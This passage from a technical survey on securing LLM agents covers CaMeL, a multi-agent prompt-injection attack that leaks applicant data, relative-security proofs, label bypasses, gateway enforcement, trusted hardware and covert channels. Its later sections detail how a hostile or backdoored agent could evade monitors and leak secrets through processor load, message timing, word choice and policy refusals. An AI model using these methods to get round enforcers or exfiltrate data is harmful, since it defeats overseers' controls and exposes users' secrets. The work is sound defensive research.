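The policies also check each tool call separately. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes, a rule that no single call violates. Like Soteria, the paper's extension checks all paths of the plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and can repair the plan. The check assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes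 rejects a safe plan.

### Untrusted text that crosses between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee does not extend to a group of agents. They built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. CaMeL protected each of the three, but without data policies. The coordinating agent received a request to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address.

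The database agent and the coordinator kept the planted text away from their planning models. But the coordinator then wrote a request to the notification agent, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and included the summary with the planted text in it. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the outside address. Labels would probably not have stopped the email, because the address now appeared to come from a trusted request.

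The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the labels attached to the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with separate channels. Individual protection gave no guarantee for the group, even though it stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but only a few less with the most capable models.

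### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

*Noninterference* is the classical property to prove when showing that no injection can make an agent leak secrets. It requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on any secret. Useful agents violate it by design. For example, if Alice wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with her free times, anyone who sends a request learns something about her calendar.

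Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the agent with a *reference agent*. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Two secret values σ₁ and σ₂ *leak* from a system if an attacker can send the same inputs in two runs, one with each secret, and observe different outputs. The real agent is *relatively secure* if

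**every pair (σ₁, σ₂) that leaks from the real agent also leaks from the reference agent.**

Both agents must start with the same stored data, but the attacker may send them different inputs. Suppose Mallory emails the assistant an order to send Alice's calendar, and it obeys. Dongol's definition allows this disclosure because Mallory could have got the same information from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request. If the assistant also reveals a password-reset code from its memory in response to the email, it does not meet the definition, because no email makes the reference agent reveal that code.

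Dongol's main result concerns a *fence*, a monitor that permanently withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Suppose the assistant looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email, which contains an instruction to open a web address with the number in it. Without a fence, the assistant opens the address, and the attacker reads the number in the server's log. A fence prevents this by withdrawing the browsing tool as soon as the assistant reads the email.

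The *fence theorem* is that any plan is relatively secure if the fence withdraws every tool an injection can call. The proof relies on the fact that the real agent differs from the reference agent only by its injected calls. The monitor refuses each of these without any visible effect, so every run of the real agent can be matched with a run of the reference agent that waits during the refused calls. The attacker observes the same outputs in both. A monitor can enforce the fence because the fence is a safety property, although relative security is not, since it compares several runs.

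The protection depends on when the agent gives up the sending tool. If it reads the email and then a secret before giving up the tool, an injected call can send the secret. If it gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send whatever was already in memory.

A fence also prevents the agent from replying to the email it has just read. Asking Alice for approval avoids this, but she has to approve the exact message. If she approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected call can use up her approval first and send private data instead of her reply.

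Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents and checked every proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. One example, which models CaMeL's labels, is secure whatever the quarantined model answers, but only because the monitor also refuses the honest reply. In another, the plan sends a harmless 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Each message passes the label check, but the choice between them can reveal one bit of the secret. Dongol has not yet analysed CaMeL's stricter mode, which is meant to prevent this.

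The fence theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol excludes search engines run by an attacker, groups of agents and hijackings that reveal nothing, so a system can still count as secure when an injection deletes Alice's files.

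An agent can also satisfy the definition while leaking much more than the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guessed four-digit PIN is right. An attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between them. An injected agent that sends the whole PIN is therefore relatively secure, although an attacker might need up to 9,999 guesses to learn the PIN from the reference agent. A stricter version of the definition rules this out by fixing the reference agent's inputs without knowledge of the secret.

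### A model or program that the adversary has altered

An adversary may have added examples to the model's training data, replaced the model file or changed the program that runs the tools. Nobody can then draw conclusions from how the agent behaved in tests, because it may misbehave only on a trigger that the attacker knows, such as a specific eight-digit number.

The gateway's spending limit still holds when an adversary controls the agent, because its fault model already included every sequence of commands the agent's account can issue. Quotas, processor turns, isolation and the automaton for revoked access also don't rely on the agent's good behaviour, so they still hold as long as the attacker has not also changed the code that enforces them.

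Once an adversary controls the agent, any figure obtained by observing its earlier behavior is no longer reliable. This includes its violation rate, the threshold of a judge calibrated on its past violations, and ProbGuard's forecasts from recorded runs. If the judge is a copy of the altered model, the trigger that subverts the agent may also subvert the judge at the same time.

CaMeL loses part of its protection. An altered planning model can turn an innocent request into a harmful plan, so the plan no longer represents what the user wants. The policies still check each call, but they depend on labels, and Garby and colleagues found a way around these. Consider a program that works with a secret bank balance and two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both initially true:

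- If the balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
- If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
- If `rich` is true, send an email.

If the balance is high, the program changes `tmp`, and CaMeL labels `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the second change, so `rich` stays true and never receives a label. The policy allows the email because all the data it checks is treated as public. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The recipient therefore learns whether the balance is high. This leak occurs because the interpreter labels a variable only when the program changes it, and a high balance prevents the change to `rich`.

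Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that its labels miss no such flow. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. If a plan never *endorses* data (explicitly declares untrusted data trustworthy), the guarantee holds even if the model is fully compromised. On the banking tasks, their agent needed endorsement for jobs such as paying a bill from a file. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both through a false bill, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies. An altered planning model could endorse any data, so the agent cannot handle the full range of tasks and keep the guarantee against a compromised model.

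If the adversary has altered the program around the model, checks inside that program are worthless too. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) therefore moves the secrets and the final decision out of that program. When the agent reads an invoice, for example, a separate gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. When the agent tries to send the invoice, the gateway adds the user's verified identity, and a policy engine approves the complete request. The approval includes a code computed from the whole request with a secret key. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, verifies the code by recomputing it, checks that the approval has not been used before, and only then retrieves the invoice.

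If a hostile agent changes the recipient after approval, the code no longer matches the request and the executor refuses it. The guarantee depends on the gateway, the data store, the policy engine and the executor, and on the agent having no other way to send email. It does not ensure that a permitted action is what the user wanted. If the policy allows invoices to go to any colleague, a hostile agent can still choose the wrong one.

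With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, the design reduced the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. But these attacks were prompt injections, which may fail because the model ignores them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests enforcement more directly by inserting the benchmark's malicious tool call into the agent's output. The call is then made whether or not the model would have followed the injection, so the result depends mainly on the enforcer. A team that wants to rely on an enforcer against an altered model should test it this way.

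### A hostile machine

A processor can run a program only if it has the program's instructions and data in usable form. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read the program's memory, change it, pause the program or run it again from an earlier copy. Encrypting the program doesn't protect it if the same machine must also hold the key.

This affects every enforcer on the machine. If the gateway has recorded 50 dollars of spending, the operator can restore yesterday's copy of the record, which shows a total of zero. The operator can also take the API key and bypass the gateway. Early mobile agents had the same problem. According to Gray and colleagues, the commercial system Telescript used a counter that each agent carried to limit how often the agent could move. This worked only under the designers' assumption that every machine was honest, since a hostile machine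 could have raised the counter again.

An adversary who operates the agent's machine can't exceed limits enforced elsewhere, such as an API provider's cap of 50 dollars a day or a limit enforced by a gateway on a machine the adversary does not control. An owner can also keep data away from a machine. Willison points out that CaMeL's planning model needs only the user's request, so it can run at a cloud provider while a smaller model on the user's own computer reads the emails. The provider could still alter the plan, but it would not see the emails.

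*Trusted hardware* can protect a program from the operator of the machine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips that run a program or a whole virtual machine in a protected area. The chip encrypts the area's memory with a key that the operating system can't read. It also provides *attestation*, which works as follows:

1. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software in the protected area.
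2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The owner, on another machine, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the intended software.
4. If both are right, the owner sends secrets to the protected area over an encrypted connection.

The team could run its gateway this way on a rented server and send it the API key only after a check succeeds. The server's operator then could not read the key or change the spending limit without being noticed.

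The protection works only if the chip has no exploitable flaws and the manufacturer's signing keys are safe, and both assumptions can fail. In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues read protected memory on Intel processors and extracted keys used for attestation. With those keys, an attacker could have produced valid signatures for software that wasn't running in a protected area. Intel issued fixes. Manufacturers also commonly exclude some physical attacks from their security guarantees, and these attacks matter when the adversary owns the building where the chips are kept.

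The gateway has to save its total outside the protected area, and encryption doesn't stop the operator from giving it an old copy after a restart. To guard against this, the gateway needs a counter that cannot go backwards or a record on another machine. The hardware also can't guarantee that the gateway keeps running, because the operator can always switch off the power.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. An agent in a protected area is as likely to follow an injected instruction as an agent outside one, and its owner may find it harder to observe.

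### Confinement and covert channels

Butler Lampson posed the reverse problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program might encode data in the bill for its work, which Lampson calls a legitimate channel because the program is supposed to send a bill. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program can notice. Lampson reserves the term "covert channel" for channels like this, which nobody intended to carry information.

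Suppose a hostile coding agent has read a 256-bit key and has no network access. The attacker also runs a program on the same server that repeatedly times a fixed calculation. In each tenth of a second, the agent either keeps the processor busy to signal 1 or stays idle to signal 0. At 10 bits per second, sending the key takes 25.6 seconds.

Other programs also cause load, so the receiver makes mistakes. If each bit arrives wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the usable rate is at most

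10 · (1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)) bits per second.

With *p* = 0.1, that is about 5.3 bits per second. Noise of this kind slows the leak but doesn't stop it, because the agent can still send the key by adding redundancy with a suitable code. Sending the key this way takes at least 48 seconds.

The team can slow the leak much further by having the operating system let the agent's load change only once every ten seconds. The rate then falls to at most 0.1 bits per second, and the key takes about 43 minutes to leak. If the team also replaces the key every half hour, at most 180 of its 256 bits leak before it changes, which leaves far too many possible keys to try. A large secret needs less protection, because even at 10 bits per second, a one-gigabyte database would take about 25 years to leak.

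To close this channel completely, the operating system has to give every program a fixed share of the processor and never give one program's unused time to another. The receiver's calculation then takes the same time whatever the agent does. But the programs may still share a memory cache, a disk or a network connection, and the system has to divide each of these into fixed shares too. Running the agent on a separate machine removes all this sharing, but leaves hardware idle much of the time.

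Even then, an agent usually has to deliver something. Suppose it may send one fixed status message an hour, and the receiver notes the second at which it arrives. There are 3,600 possible seconds, so the timing of each message carries up to log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits, and the agent can leak the key in about 22 hours. The gateway can remove this channel by sending exactly one message on the hour, whether or not the agent has supplied one. It can't do the same for free text. If a report contains 100 places where two wordings are equally good, the agent can hide 100 bits in it, and three reports are enough to leak the key.

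An enforcer's refusals can reveal information too. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a loop that lets the planning model try again after an error. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can be written so that the policy blocks it only if a certain bit of a secret key is 1. Whether the program is blocked reveals that bit, and nothing tracks this leak or limits the number of attempts. A 256-bit key would leak completely after 256 attempts, and a limit of ten attempts a day would extend this to 26 days. Dongol likewise finds that some agents are secure only if attackers can't see what the monitor refuses.

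None of these channels can leak the team's API key, because the agent never has it. Data that the agent needs for its work is harder to withhold. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a cloud model writes a program to summarise a confidential contract that the model never sees. A compiler rejects any program that could print the contract or send it to the cloud model, and a trusted local model writes the summary. The user sees the summary, while the cloud model receives only a placeholder. The placeholder's arrival time may still depend on the contract's length.
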